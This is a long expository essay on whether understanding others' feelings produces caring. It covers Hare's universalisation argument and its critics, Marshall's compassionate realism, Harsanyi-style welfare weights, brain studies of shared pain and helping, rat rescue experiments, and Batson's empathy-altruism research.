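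The torturer can therefore fully have the preference that Hare's principle gives him and continue torturing. He prefers that the pain stop in the hypothetical case where he is the prisoner. He does not even need to quarantine this preference from his decisions, because it is not about his actual situation.

Hare answered by appealing to universality. A moral judgement must prescribe the same thing in all three cases, so the lecturer tries extending one of his preferences to the other cases and checks whether it outweighs the opposing preference in each. With John alone, this gives the utilitarian result, because the lecturer's +4 for cycling outweighs John's −3. With both students, he compares his +4 with John's −3 in one imaginary case and Mary's −2 in another, and it outweighs each separately. He therefore cycles, although the preferences against it are stronger in total.

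Persson suggested that the lecturer should pretend not to know which of the three people he is, and treat each possibility as equally likely. The expected value of cycling is then (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so he drives. Hare didn't want make-believe in moral reasoning, and Persson himself saw that the device fits badly with Hare's demand that people use all the relevant information they have. Rabinowicz adds that nobody would really accept a conclusion whose premises he only pretends to accept. In *Odwracanie ról* (2010), he replied to Krzysztof Saja's proposal to assume that the hypothetical situations are real, which he resists for related reasons.

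With Bertil Strömberg, Rabinowicz had earlier proposed a repair without pretence. The lecturer starts with the preferences (+4, −3, −2) and has to reach a uniform set (x, x, x), because a moral judgement must be the same for every position. He should change his mind as little as possible, so he picks the x that is closest to where he started. If one measures distance in the usual geometrical way, he has to minimise

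√[(x − 4)² + (x + 3)² + (x + 2)²]

and the answer is the average, −1/3. But there are other ways to measure distance. If one just adds up the sizes of the three changes, the best x is the middle value, −2. Both methods put the lecturer in his car, but they can disagree. For preferences of +6, 0 and −3, the average is +1, in favour of the action, while the middle value is 0. So the utilitarian result depends on choosing the geometrical measure, which gives extra weight to large changes. That looks like a concern for fairness between people, which utilitarianism doesn't have, and Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain it.

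Rabinowicz now thinks a suggestion by Daniel Elstein is closer to Hare. On this suggestion, the lecturer first turns each preference into a consideration that counts for or against cycling in all three cases. Every case then contains considerations of +4, −3 and −2, which conflict and add up to −1. But Rabinowicz can't say why the lecturer should universalise each preference before deciding anything.

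Zeno Vendler, another philosopher, thought this effort was unnecessary. He argued that when the lecturer imagines being John, he imagines the actual situation as it is for John, not a second world in which he has turned into John. All his preferences are then about the same bicycle ride, and they can conflict. Rabinowicz finds this attractive but thinks it leaves Hare worse off. Conditional reflection was plausible because people care about themselves, including what would happen to them in other circumstances. If the lecturer has only taken up John's point of view, the person waiting is John, and the lecturer's concern for himself doesn't extend to John.

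This seems to me the central difficulty, and no choice of arithmetic removes it.

The imagined case has implications for how to treat John only if the person in it is John rather than the lecturer, and the lecturer already cares about John.

### Declining to moralise

All these repairs rely on the lecturer wanting to reach a moral judgement, and Hare accepted that he might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in *Moral Thinking*, anyone can escape the argument by declining to moralise, which means deciding only what he will do and never asking what he ought to do. Such an amoralist is a problem for the idea that knowledge brings moral motivation, because Hare's theory allows him to know everything. The lecturer can imagine being John and Mary, acquire the preferences about those cases, and still cycle to work.

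Hare had been a prisoner of the Japanese during the Second World War. In an unpublished paper from 1949–50, he imagined an interpreter trying to persuade a camp commander not to send sick men out to work on the railway. The interpreter describes the consequences of each choice as vividly as he can. After that, Hare wrote, "I can only leave him to choose". Hare later argued that reason can settle far more than this, but his later theory still leaves the commander free to choose.

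Hare's description of an ideal moral thinker, the archangel, leads to a similar conclusion. An archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses such as partiality to himself. Hare argued that archangels would never disagree in their moral judgements, but Sobel points out in *‘Objective Prescriptions’, A Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism* that nothing in the idea of an archangel requires him to make any. Hare also listed freedom from partiality separately from knowledge, which he would hardly have needed to do if complete knowledge of other people's preferences made a person impartial.

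A torturer who does moralise may still continue. He might sincerely accept that others should torture him if he were hiding a secret that could save a city. In the 1960s Hare conceded that his argument did not work against such a "fanatic". He later argued that an ideal is just another preference and must be weighed against the preferences it would frustrate, so a fanatic who puts his ideal first is a kind of egoist. This reply works only if the fanatic has agreed to count everyone's preferences equally.

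It is also common for someone to agree that she ought to visit her mother and then stay at home. Hare said that in such cases she is either psychologically unable to go or using "ought" in a weakened sense. This preserves the link between moral judgement and motive, but makes it depend partly on what he was willing to count as a full moral judgement. Sobel disputes that Hare's premises follow from the meanings of "ought" and "I". Daskal thinks that a more modest version of the argument works and puts real constraints on moral judgements, though it doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself. Even that version does not constrain someone who makes no moral judgements.

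### Marshall on being in touch with pain

The philosopher Colin Marshall argues that the unmoved observer is missing something, whether or not he makes moral judgements. In an example from his book *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018), two men see a wombat struggling to free its injured leg from a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman, who feels moved to help. Rupert feels no pain and steps back to watch with cool curiosity. Rupert may have many true beliefs about the wombat, but Marshall thinks only Rahman is in touch with its pain.

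A review of Marshall's *Compassionate Moral Realism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains what he means by being "in touch" with a property. A person is in touch with an object's property if the object has that property and a single representation both makes the object present in her experience and reveals the property to her. Marshall imagines a woman, Mary, who sees colour only as far as the tip of her nose. She looks at a red rose and sees it as colourless, while seeing exactly the same red on her nose. The rose is present in her experience and the red is revealed to her, but not in the same representation, so she is not in touch with the redness of the rose.

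Marshall argues that being in touch is a good that no amount of other knowledge can replace. He compares two versions of a blind woman, Leila. One knows the layout of a studio and can imagine it accurately. The other has learned to use echoes so well that she has something like a perception of the room. If all he wanted was a full grasp of the world around him, he says, he would rather be the second Leila. His earlier paper *Lockean Empathy* (2016) makes a related comparison with John Locke's view that our ideas of shape resemble the shapes of things, while our ideas of colour resemble nothing in them. On this account, being pained by someone's pain resembles that pain as an idea of roundness resembles a ball.

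The motive comes from a theory on which pain is a sort of command. The wombat's pain commands it to change the state of its foot, and Rahman's pain commands him to change the state of that same foot. On this theory, he can't have the experience without an urge to help. In an example from Bollen and Marshall's *Empathy vs. Compassion* (2024), Akhil has a headache and feels a motive to get rid of it. Berit's compassion includes a motive to get rid of Akhil's headache, not any headache of her own. She will act on it unless she has competing motives or something interferes with her ability to act. Bollen and Marshall use "empathy" to mean attending appropriately to how another's experience is like and unlike one's own, which requires neither a matching feeling nor a motive to help.

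Rupert, like the torturer, can have excellent cognitive empathy. Marshall claims only that there is a further kind of understanding, and that it motivates the people who have it. If he is right, knowing and caring are still separable, but an uncaring observer understands the world less well.

A third walker, Ruphurt, poses a problem for this view. He sees the wombat and feels excruciating pain in his own leg, as if the trap had closed on it, though he knows his leg is fine. Marshall admits that this pain resembles the wombat's more fully than Rahman's does, but he denies that Ruphurt is in touch with the wombat's pain, because Ruphurt doesn't feel it as the wombat's. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that Marshall can't easily say this. Commands are neither true nor false, so to explain how Rahman's pain gets reality right, Marshall has to place the command inside a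 belief about what one would have to do to heed the wombat's pain. But Ruphurt could likewise place his pain inside the belief that this is how it feels to the wombat. He would then grasp the pain at least as well as Rahman does, without having any motive to help.

Ruphurt resembles Anna when she imagines Ben's desire for the last slice of cake and ends up wanting it herself. Both take on another's feeling, but it is directed at the wrong person. Rahman is kind because his pain is directed at the wombat. It is not obvious that knowledge explains this difference, because Ruphurt also knows whose leg is in the trap.

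The same review describes an imaginary drug, the Intention-Stopper, which lets people feel compassion but temporarily prevents them from acting on it. Someone who wanted to be in touch with reality but avoid the sacrifices of helping could take it in advance, because he would not yet feel the compassion that would make him want to help. The reviewer also cites research finding that the emotions that lead people to relieve suffering are often slightly pleasant. If so, many people who help are not in the matching state that Marshall describes, and caring doesn't depend on it.

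In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq defends a view close to Marshall's. He uses Bertrand Russell's idea that a person who feels a headache knows it directly, by acquaintance, and not just by knowing truths about it. Atiq takes suffering to consist of a pain and a felt aversion to it. Anyone acquainted with another's suffering would therefore be acquainted with the aversion too, and Atiq argues that she would necessarily be motivated to relieve the suffering. But he also holds that nobody can be directly acquainted with another's suffering. People can only approximate it through empathic distress, which can make them turn away. Atiq thinks that those who help instead show a kind of intellectual courage, like people who resist wishful thinking. His account of why actual people help therefore requires a virtue as well as an experience, and Rupert may reply that he has no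 need for that virtue.

### Comparing lives without caring about them

Economists have approached other people's preferences from a different direction. Utilitarians want to add up what different people gain and lose, and Hare's +4 and −3 assume that this makes sense. Jeremy Bentham, in a passage that opens Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, complained that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". The economist John Harsanyi's solution was to have a spectator rank pairs, each consisting of an outcome and a person to be in that outcome. Anna might prefer being herself with a cold to being Ben with a migraine. Binmore calls a ranking of this kind an *empathetic preference*. One can write the value of being person i in outcome x as

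V(x, i) = aᵢuᵢ(x) + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0

Here uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from x, and the numbers aᵢ and bᵢ convert it to the spectator's common scale, as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The spectator would rather be i in x than j in y if V(x, i) is greater than V(y, j). The formula preserves each person's ranking of the outcomes, but it doesn't describe what the spectator would do for anyone.

A *sympathetic preference* does. If Anna has one towards Ben, she ranks outcomes by

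U(x) = V(x, Anna) + w × V(x, Ben)

where w is the *welfare weight*, the number by which she multiplies Ben's utility before adding it to her own. The two V terms cover only what Anna and Ben each have at stake personally, before any concern for the other. At w = 1 she counts his good equally with hers, and at w = 0 she ignores it. If w is negative, his losses are gains to her.

Suppose Anna and Ben both have headaches at a party, and Anna has the only painkiller. She can take it, give it to Ben, or take it and turn up the music, which she would slightly dislike and he would hate. The numbers are invented.

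| What Anna does | Being Anna | Being Ben | U if w = 0 | U if w = 0.5 | U if w = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the pill | 8 | 2 | **8** | 9 | 7 |
| Gives Ben the pill | 6 | 7 | 6 | **9.5** | 2.5 |
| Takes the pill and turns up the music | 7 | −2 | 7 | 6 | **8** |

Changing the weight w doesn't change the columns for being Anna and being Ben. Anna knows that the pill would do Ben more good (5 points) than it would do her (2 points), and that she would much rather be herself without it than Ben without it. With this same understanding of Ben, she takes the pill herself at a weight of 0, gives it to him at 0.5, and at −0.5 puts up with louder music because it hurts his head.

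The example also shows how hard it can be to infer caring from behavior. Anna gives Ben the pill only if w is above 0.4, and turns up the music only if it is below −0.25. Anywhere in between, she takes the pill and leaves him alone, so someone watching can't tell mild goodwill from indifference or mild spite. Misjudging how much Ben would benefit can also look like a lack of concern. If Anna thinks the pill would do him only half as much good, 2.5 points instead of 5, then at w = 0.5 its benefit to him adds 1.25 to her total. That is less than the 2 points she would give up, so she keeps the pill, although she cares about him as much as before.

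Harsanyi derived an impartial morality from empathetic preferences by asking what the spectator would choose if she had an equal chance of being each person. Taking the pill would then be worth (8 + 2)/2 = 5 to Anna, giving it away 6.5, and turning up the music 2.5, so she would give it to Ben. This ranks the options as a welfare weight of 1 would. But the weight comes from pretending that she might turn out to be Ben, as it did in Persson's repair of Hare. When she stops pretending, she still makes the same comparison but no longer has her reason for acting on it.

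Scholars disagree about whether empathetic preferences can measure what Harsanyi wanted them to measure. Gandjour (2024) argues in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* that neither Harsanyi's model nor several newer ones can compare the strengths of different people's preferences. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014) raises a problem about identity much like the one that Vendler's proposal created for Hare. If Ben has characteristics that Anna could not acquire without ceasing to be Anna, she can't fully imagine being him. To solve this, the paper bases the comparisons on sympathy, an attitude of care and concern, and lets different sympathetic spectators reach different rankings. At least the people who set the scale would then need to care about others before they could compare preferences. Someone who cared nothing for Ben could still learn the scale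 from them and use it to work out how loud to play the music.

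## Sharing another's pain and its effect on helping

In Marshall's example, Rahman is pained by the wombat's pain and wants to free it. Brain researchers have studied how literally people feel one another's pain, and whether people who feel it less also help less. Pain is a better test case than patience or a taste for risk, because being in pain normally includes wanting it to stop. If Anna registers Ben's headache with the same processes that make her own headaches unpleasant, some of her aversion to pain may extend to his.

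### What overlapping brain activity can show

Singer and colleagues (2004), in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, scanned volunteers while they received a painful stimulus, and again while a signal indicated that a loved one in the same room was receiving one. The anterior insula and the front of the anterior cingulate cortex, two regions linked to how unpleasant a pain is, were active both times. Several regions linked to pain's sensory qualities, such as the sensorimotor cortex, were active only when the volunteers were in pain themselves. Singer's group concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the sensation.

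A brain region can be active both when people feel pain and when they know someone else is in pain, without serving the same function in each case. The smallest unit that a scanner measures contains thousands of neurons, and different ones may be firing. The insula and the cingulate also respond to much besides pain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites a database of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which these regions were among the most often active across all kinds of task. A signal that a loved one is being hurt is alarming, and alarm alone might produce the overlap.

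Krishnan and colleagues therefore compared whole patterns of brain activity. A pattern assigns a weight to each small patch of the brain, and the weighted sum of activity is a score that should rise with the pain. Their 28 volunteers felt heat of 46 to 48°C on a forearm or foot, and also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet while imagining that the injuries were their own. A pattern from earlier research on felt pain gave the strongest heat a higher score than the weakest in every volunteer. But it gave the worst pictured injuries a higher score than the mildest in only 32 per cent of volunteers, which is no better than chance. A new pattern, trained on responses to the pictures, ranked the pictures correctly in every volunteer and the heat in 64 per cent, which was also indistinguishable from chance. The regions that contributed most to the new pattern included the dorsomedial prefrontal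 cortex, where activity tracked a partner's preferences in the scans by Nicolle and colleagues. On this evidence, seeing someone in pain is more like working out what they think than like being hurt.

Feeling heat on the arm and seeing a picture of an injured foot differ in more than who is in pain, although the pattern for pictures worked almost as well without the visual areas at the back of the brain. Gallo, Paracampo and colleagues (2018), in *The causal role of the somatosensory cortex in prosocial behaviour*, raise a different objection. In research on actions, only about 10 per cent of the neurons involved in performing an action also respond to the sight of it. If pain works the same way, a pattern trained on felt pain mostly reflects the other 90 per cent and could miss the shared cells. *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports such cells in rats,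 but an ordinary brain scan can't distinguish them in people.

*Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* describes a middle position, that the shared activity represents arousal or bad feeling in general rather than pain specifically. That might be enough to motivate helping, since Anna can feel bad about Ben's headache and want it to stop without feeling the ache herself.

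### Dulling one's own pain

Brain scans alone can't show whether sharing another person's pain depends on feeling pain oneself. *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation suggest that empathy for pain* (Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a pill that contained no drug. The experimenters told 49 of the 102 volunteers that it was a powerful painkiller, and the other 53 served as controls. The volunteers then received electric shocks and watched another person apparently receive them. The experimenters had made clear that the pill did not change the other person's pain.

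The placebo group rated their own shocks as less painful than the controls did (by 0.79 standard deviations). They also rated the other person's pain lower (0.52) and found it less unpleasant to watch (0.44). Activity in the insula and cingulate was lower too, by similar amounts for their own shocks (0.46) and the other person's (0.40).

In a second experiment, all 50 volunteers took the fake painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors on which the body's own painkillers act. Naltrexone largely cancelled the placebo's effect. Volunteers who took it rated their own pain 0.62 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, the other person's pain 0.70 higher, and the unpleasantness of watching 0.63 higher. Their ratings were similar to those of the untreated controls in the first experiment.

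These results fit the idea that people use their own pain system to feel for others, but they could also come from a mistaken belief about the shocks. Someone who finds the shocks mild may conclude that the machine gives mild shocks. Her own state would then distort her estimate of someone else's, as it does when people misjudge what a mug is worth to its owner. Watching would also upset her less, because she would think the other person was in less pain. Naltrexone doesn't rule this out, because restoring her own pain also restores her reason for thinking that the shocks hurt.

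The same laboratory, in Vienna, has since tried to remove the influence of beliefs. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone on one visit and a placebo on another, telling them both times that the pill would improve the brain scan. Naltrexone reduced people's own pain by 0.43 standard deviations and the unpleasantness of watching another person in pain by 0.36, although the researchers had expected it to increase both pain and empathy. Ratings of the other person's pain fell by 0.21, which was not significant.

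Felt pain and shared unpleasantness again changed together, as expected if they have a common source, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. The effects were no larger than the smallest the study could reliably detect, and naltrexone made no detectable difference to how long people could keep a hand in cold water. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that the placebo findings all come from their laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated, though other researchers have reported similar results with a real painkiller, acetaminophen (paracetamol).

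### Squeezing a handle to spare someone shocks

Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, tested whether the fake painkiller affects what people do as well as how they rate another's pain. They gave it to 45 volunteers and compared them with 45 who took nothing. Each volunteer made 75 choices between resting, which meant another participant would get six shocks, and squeezing a handle to prevent one to five of those shocks. The squeeze took 30 to 70 per cent of the volunteer's full strength. The other participant was working with the experimenters and received no shocks during this task.

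The placebo group helped less often when squeezing would spare the other person only one shock. When it would spare two or more, the groups did not differ. When the placebo group did help, it squeezed slightly less hard, averaging 0.43 on the study's scale against 0.44. Both groups tried about equally hard to earn a bonus for themselves, so the pill probably hadn't just made people sluggish, although the experimenters checked this with only one trial.

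The placebo group and the controls gave nearly the same ratings of the other person's pain and of how unpleasant it was to watch, with differences of at most 0.15 standard deviations. These ratings don't support the chain of effects that Gamble and colleagues describe, in which the pill reduces sharing and less sharing leads to less help. The pill may therefore have affected helping in some other way. The placebo group had also gone through a session of shocks and encouraging feedback to strengthen their belief in the pill, while the controls just waited.

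Hartmann and colleagues found more support for the chain when they looked at individuals. People who felt less pain from their own shocks tended to find the other person's shocks less unpleasant, and those who found them less unpleasant tended to help less. This analysis was exploratory and does not isolate the effect of the pill, because some people are more sensitive than others to begin with, which could affect all three measures. Still, people who found the other's pain more unpleasant tended to help slightly more (a correlation of 0.22), while how severe they thought the pain was had almost no correlation with helping (0.01).

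Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the pill mattered only when one shock was at stake because people feel a strong obligation when they can prevent a lot of pain, and a small change in feeling can't override it. The welfare weight w from the painkiller example gives another possible explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each shock is 1 unit of harm, the effort of a squeeze is as bad for the helper as 0.4 units of harm to herself, and the pill lowers her w from 0.5 to 0.35. Sparing the other person one shock is worth 0.5 to her without the pill, so she squeezes, but only 0.35 with it, so she rests. Sparing five shocks is worth 2.5 without the pill and 1.75 with it, so she squeezes either way. On this account, sharing another's pain mostly changes decisions in which the value of helping is close to the effort required. The account also suggests that the pill should matter more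 at some levels of effort than at others, but the experiment gave no sign of that.

### Misjudging another's pain

Helping can also change because people misjudge how much help someone needs. Gallo and colleagues studied the somatosensory cortex, which registers sensations from the body and has a separate area for the hand. Their volunteers watched videos of a woman or man in pain. The videos showed either the person's hand reacting to a blow from a belt or their face reacting to a shock. Before each blow or shock, the volunteers got €6 and could give up part of it to make the next one milder. They gave a little over €2 on average, and more when the person seemed to be in more pain. In the first experiment, activity in the hand area, recorded from the scalp, was correlated with how much people gave.

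The experimenters then used magnetic pulses to disturb the hand area in another group, and compared the results with those from a sham treatment in the same people. They analyzed data from 15 of them. Suppose, for example, that a volunteer gives 50 cents for each point of pain she sees.

| | Gives for mild pain (2 points) | Gives for severe pain (6 points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | €1.00 | €3.00 | €2.00 |
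| Sees pain less clearly (reads 2 as 3, and 6 as 5) | €1.50 | €2.50 | €2.00 |
| Cares half as much | €0.50 | €1.50 | €1.00 |

If the pulses make her perceive the pain less accurately, her gifts track it less closely but stay the same size on average. If they make her care less, her average gift falls too.

The pulses seemed to make people less able to tell how much pain the other person was in. When only the hand was visible, each step up in pain raised donations by 0.54 standard deviations under the sham treatment and by 0.45 under the real one. The average donation did not change detectably, and the pulses made no difference when people could see the face. In a third experiment, with 25 people, Gallo and colleagues applied a weak current that they expected to boost activity in the hand area. People's ratings of pain in the hand videos became slightly more accurate. The researchers concluded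 that the region helps turn the sight of a struck hand into an estimate of pain, which other parts of the brain use to decide how much to give.

Shared activity in this region therefore seems to contribute more to cognitive empathy than to the motive to help. Disrupting it made people's help less closely matched to the other person's pain, but apparently no less generous. However, with 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest drop in generosity, and the difference between hand and face videos was only just significant (p = 0.04).

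Brain stimulation can have opposite effects on empathy for different kinds of pain. *A causal and dissociable role for the right inferior frontal gyrus* (De Lillo, Korpal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 52 young adults that targeted two frontal regions. Stimulating the one at the side of the frontal lobe raised ratings of the physical pain in pictures but lowered ratings of the social pain.

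The evidence that sharing another's pain causes people to help is weaker than the evidence that this sharing depends on their own pain. In typical brains, sharing probably does contribute to some helping, mainly when the decision is close. People may still be able to help without it, though no one in these experiments lost the capacity to share pain altogether. The placebo group helped as much as the controls whenever they could prevent at least two shocks, perhaps because a sense of duty or empathic concern was enough. Sharing doesn't guarantee help either, since how bad people felt about the shocks correlated only weakly (0.22) with how often they helped.

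### Rats that free other rats

*Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* describes cells in the cingulate that respond both to a rat's own pain and to another's, and an experiment that used an injected drug to silence that region temporarily. Rats usually freeze when they see another rat receive shocks. Six rats with a silenced cingulate froze much less than eight injected with saline, but both groups froze equally at a sound they had learned to fear. The region is therefore needed for catching another's fear, but not for freezing or for fear in general.

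A rat that freezes when it sees another rat shocked is showing emotional contagion, not merely copying what it sees. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* notes that observers don't freeze at exactly the same moments as the shocked rat and don't imitate its jumps. But freezing doesn't help the shocked rat, so evidence of a link to helping has to come from other tests.

In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that rats learn to open the door of a tube in which a cagemate is trapped, which they took as a sign of empathy. Alan Silberberg and others replied that the free rat may simply want company. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (2024), Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, including Silberberg, question whether the trapped animal even suffers. After they locked hamsters in a tube for fifteen minutes, the hamsters stayed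 near it and went back in. But walking into an open tube is different from being locked in one, and rats may mind being trapped more than hamsters do.

Some of the door-opening may also be habit. According to *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that have freed others keep opening the box when it is empty. But habit can't explain all of it. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening response*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained rats to open the door, then found that they opened it faster and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube. A wish for company would explain that difference just as well as empathy.

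In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Bartal, removed company as a reward for helping. When the free rat opened the door, the trapped rat escaped into a separate part of the arena behind a clear, perforated divider, which left the two further apart than before. Over twelve daily sessions, five of eight rats regularly freed a cagemate and four of eight freed a stranger of an unfamiliar strain. None of the eight rats with an empty tube learned to open it. In a later group of 56 rats, 31 became regular openers.

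The researchers also inhibited the nucleus accumbens, a reward region that is active in the ordinary version of the test. The rats became less sociable but kept freeing others. Wanting company and freeing a trapped rat therefore seem to depend partly on different brain processes, which suggests that Silberberg's explanation is incomplete. It may still partly explain why rats seldom free strangers of another strain in the ordinary test. Perhaps they are more willing to let a stranger out than to share the arena with it.

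The experiment with the divider does not show whether the free rat is trying to end its own distress or the other rat's. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, note the suspicion that rodents rescue others to avoid being alarmed themselves. The free rats could not leave the arena, and the more often they had opened the door, the more likely they were to open it again. They could have learned to do this because it relieved their own alarm, even if they did not care whether the other rat was free.

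## Concern for others and the question of altruism

Some of the people in Daniel Batson's experiments could leave, unlike the rats in the divided arena. If Anna helps Ben only because his suffering upsets her, she should be just as content to leave when that is easier than helping. But if she wants him to feel better, leaving won't accomplish that.

Batson was testing the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, the claim that empathic concern produces altruistic motivation. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) call a motive altruistic only if its ultimate goal is to benefit someone else. If Anna calls Ben a taxi so that he will think well of her, his getting to bed is only a means to that goal. If she helps him for his own sake, she may still feel pleased with herself afterwards, so her pleasure doesn't show that it was her goal. The rival view, universal egoism, is that people's ultimate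 goal is always some benefit to themselves. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), Batson quotes La Rochefoucauld, who thought that even the most disinterested love is "a kind of bargain".

One clear case of altruism would refute universal egoism, whereas Batson's hypothesis allows for any amount of selfish helping, as well as altruism from sources other than empathic concern. In a reply to a reader published by the National Humanities Center (2009), he suggested that much of the helping by children and other primates does not come from empathic concern, but left open whether any of that helping is altruistic.

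### Taking Elaine's shocks

*Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981) reports experiments in which female students watched another student, Elaine, receive electric shocks while she worked on a task. They thought they were seeing her live, but she was working with the experimenters and appeared on videotape. After two trials in which Elaine was clearly suffering, the experimenters asked each student whether she would take the remaining shocks herself.

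Some students knew from the start that they had to watch only the first two trials. The others expected to watch all of them, up to ten. In the first experiment, the experimenters also showed each of the 44 students a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. They made her answers either much like the student's own or quite different, because people tend to feel more concern for someone who resembles them. The percentages of students who offered to take the shocks were as follows.

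| | Could leave after two trials | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (less concern) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (more concern) | 91% | 82% |

Students who had little in common with Elaine behaved as an egoist would. Most helped if they would otherwise have to keep watching her, and most left if they could. Most of those who resembled her helped whether or not they could leave. Each figure comes from only about eleven students, so the gap between 91 and 82 per cent is one person. But Nichols reports that Batson's group found the same pattern across many different studies.

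Similarity may also increase helping for a reason other than concern, since Nichols points out that people like those who share their attitudes and naturally help people they like. The second experiment avoided this problem by giving students a placebo and telling some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, and others that it would make them uneasy. Students who attributed their warm feelings to the pill would interpret the rest of their reaction to Elaine as distress, while those who attributed their unease to it would interpret the rest as concern. When leaving was easy, 83 per cent of those who thought they felt concern offered to help, compared with 33 per cent of those who thought they felt distress.

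These results are strong evidence against the simplest egoistic explanation, that people find another's distress unpleasant and will either stop it or leave to avoid it, as they would with bad music. People's behaviour in emergencies is also evidence against it. In a 1974 experiment that Nichols describes, a man cried out and pretended that an electric shock had knocked him unconscious. Everyone who passed the room offered help, and over 90 per cent did so even when he was still touching the equipment and might have been dangerous to approach.

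But a student who is upset by the thought that Elaine is still getting shocks will stay upset after leaving the room, and taking the shocks in her place may be the only way to get rid of the thought. Nichols accepts that this kind of distress would explain Batson's results equally well as sympathy. In 2009, Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tried to rule out this explanation by leading some participants to expect that they would soon forget the person in need. Participants who only wanted peace of mind should then have had no need to help. People who felt concern still helped, at least when they believed what the experimenters told them about their memory.

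### Guilt, praise, sadness and merging

People may also help to earn praise or escape blame. In 1986, Batson and several colleagues asked participants whether they would spend time with a lonely woman, and let some of them answer in secret. Participants who felt concern for her offered more time even when nobody else would know. People who decide in secret may still help to avoid guilt, so in 1988 Batson's group gave some participants an excuse not to help by telling them that most others had declined. The excuse reduced helping among those who felt little concern, but it made little difference to the rest. In the same series of studies, people who felt concern were about as pleased when the other person's trouble ended without their help as when they had ended it themselves. If they had been hoping for praise or pride, they should have been disappointed to miss the chance to help.

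The evidence about sadness is less clear. The psychologist Robert Cialdini argued that concern makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In 1987, his group gave people a fake drug that would supposedly hold their mood steady for a while, so that helping could not improve it. Concern then did little to make them help. In a 1989 experiment, Batson's group led people to expect that something else would soon cheer them up whether or not they helped, and those who felt concern helped anyway. The two findings conflict, but believing that a drug is controlling one's mood is unusual and might change how people respond to someone in need for reasons unrelated to sadness.

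Ten years later, Cialdini's group proposed that people help those with whom they feel at one. They asked participants to imagine someone in trouble, from a near stranger to a close relative, and to say how much they would help. Feelings of oneness predicted the answers, and concern predicted little more once the researchers controlled for oneness. They argued that if Anna sees part of herself in Ben, helping him is partly helping herself. Batson objected that saying what one would do for an imaginary person is not the same as helping a real one, and his group's experiments with an apparently real appeal found no sign that oneness explained the help.

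It is also unclear why merging self and other would make help selfish. If Anna could not tell Ben's headache from her own, she might take the painkiller herself. She gives it to Ben, so she knows who has the headache. If "oneness" means only that Ben's good matters to her as much as her own, then her welfare weight for him is 1, and her help is a clear case of altruism.

Batson's position is better supported, although each experiment removes only one selfish motive at a time and depends on participants believing a cover story. A defender of egoism can always propose another hidden reward. So far, each proposal has either led to a wrong prediction or, like the sadness and merging explanations, produced disputed results.

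### Does imagining another's feelings produce concern?

Batson thought that empathic concern requires noticing that someone is in need and taking that person's perspective. In many experiments, his group used written instructions to vary whether people took the other person's perspective. In one that Nichols describes, people saw a tape about a student with two broken legs, after being told either to imagine how she felt or to attend carefully to the information. Those told to imagine her feelings were more likely to help when they could easily avoid helping. Nichols suggests that the thought that she is suffering may be enough to motivate help, and people who imagine how she feels also spend more time on that thought. The result therefore may not be direct evidence that simulation itself produces the motive.

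A more basic problem is that a difference between two groups does not show which one changed. Many of these experiments compared people who imagined the other's feelings with people who were told to stay objective and avoid getting "caught up" in them. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, looked for studies that also included people given no special instructions. They gathered 177 results from 85 papers and measured differences in reported concern in standard deviations.

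| Comparison | Number of results | Difference in concern |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining the other's feelings, against staying objective | 107 | 0.68 |
| No special instructions, against staying objective | 13 | 0.45 |
| Imagining the other's feelings, against no special instructions | 18 | 0.08 |

Asking people to imagine another's feelings did not detectably increase their concern, whereas asking them to stay objective reduced it by almost half a standard deviation. So the people Batson's group had labelled "high empathy" were probably close to normal, and being told to stay objective had made the others unusually detached.

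McAuliffe and colleagues also checked whether journals' preference for positive results had distorted the figures. Nine methods put the effect of imagining, compared with no instructions, between 0.03 and 0.10. For imagining compared with staying objective, the estimates ranged much more widely, from 0.05 to 0.68, and 84 per cent of those studies had reported a significant effect, more than expected from their sample sizes. The 0.68 is therefore probably too high. McAuliffe and colleagues still think there is a real, medium-sized effect, partly because the one preregistered experiment on the question found the same pattern. In that experiment, people without instructions reported concern of 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7, and people told to stay objective reported 5.07.

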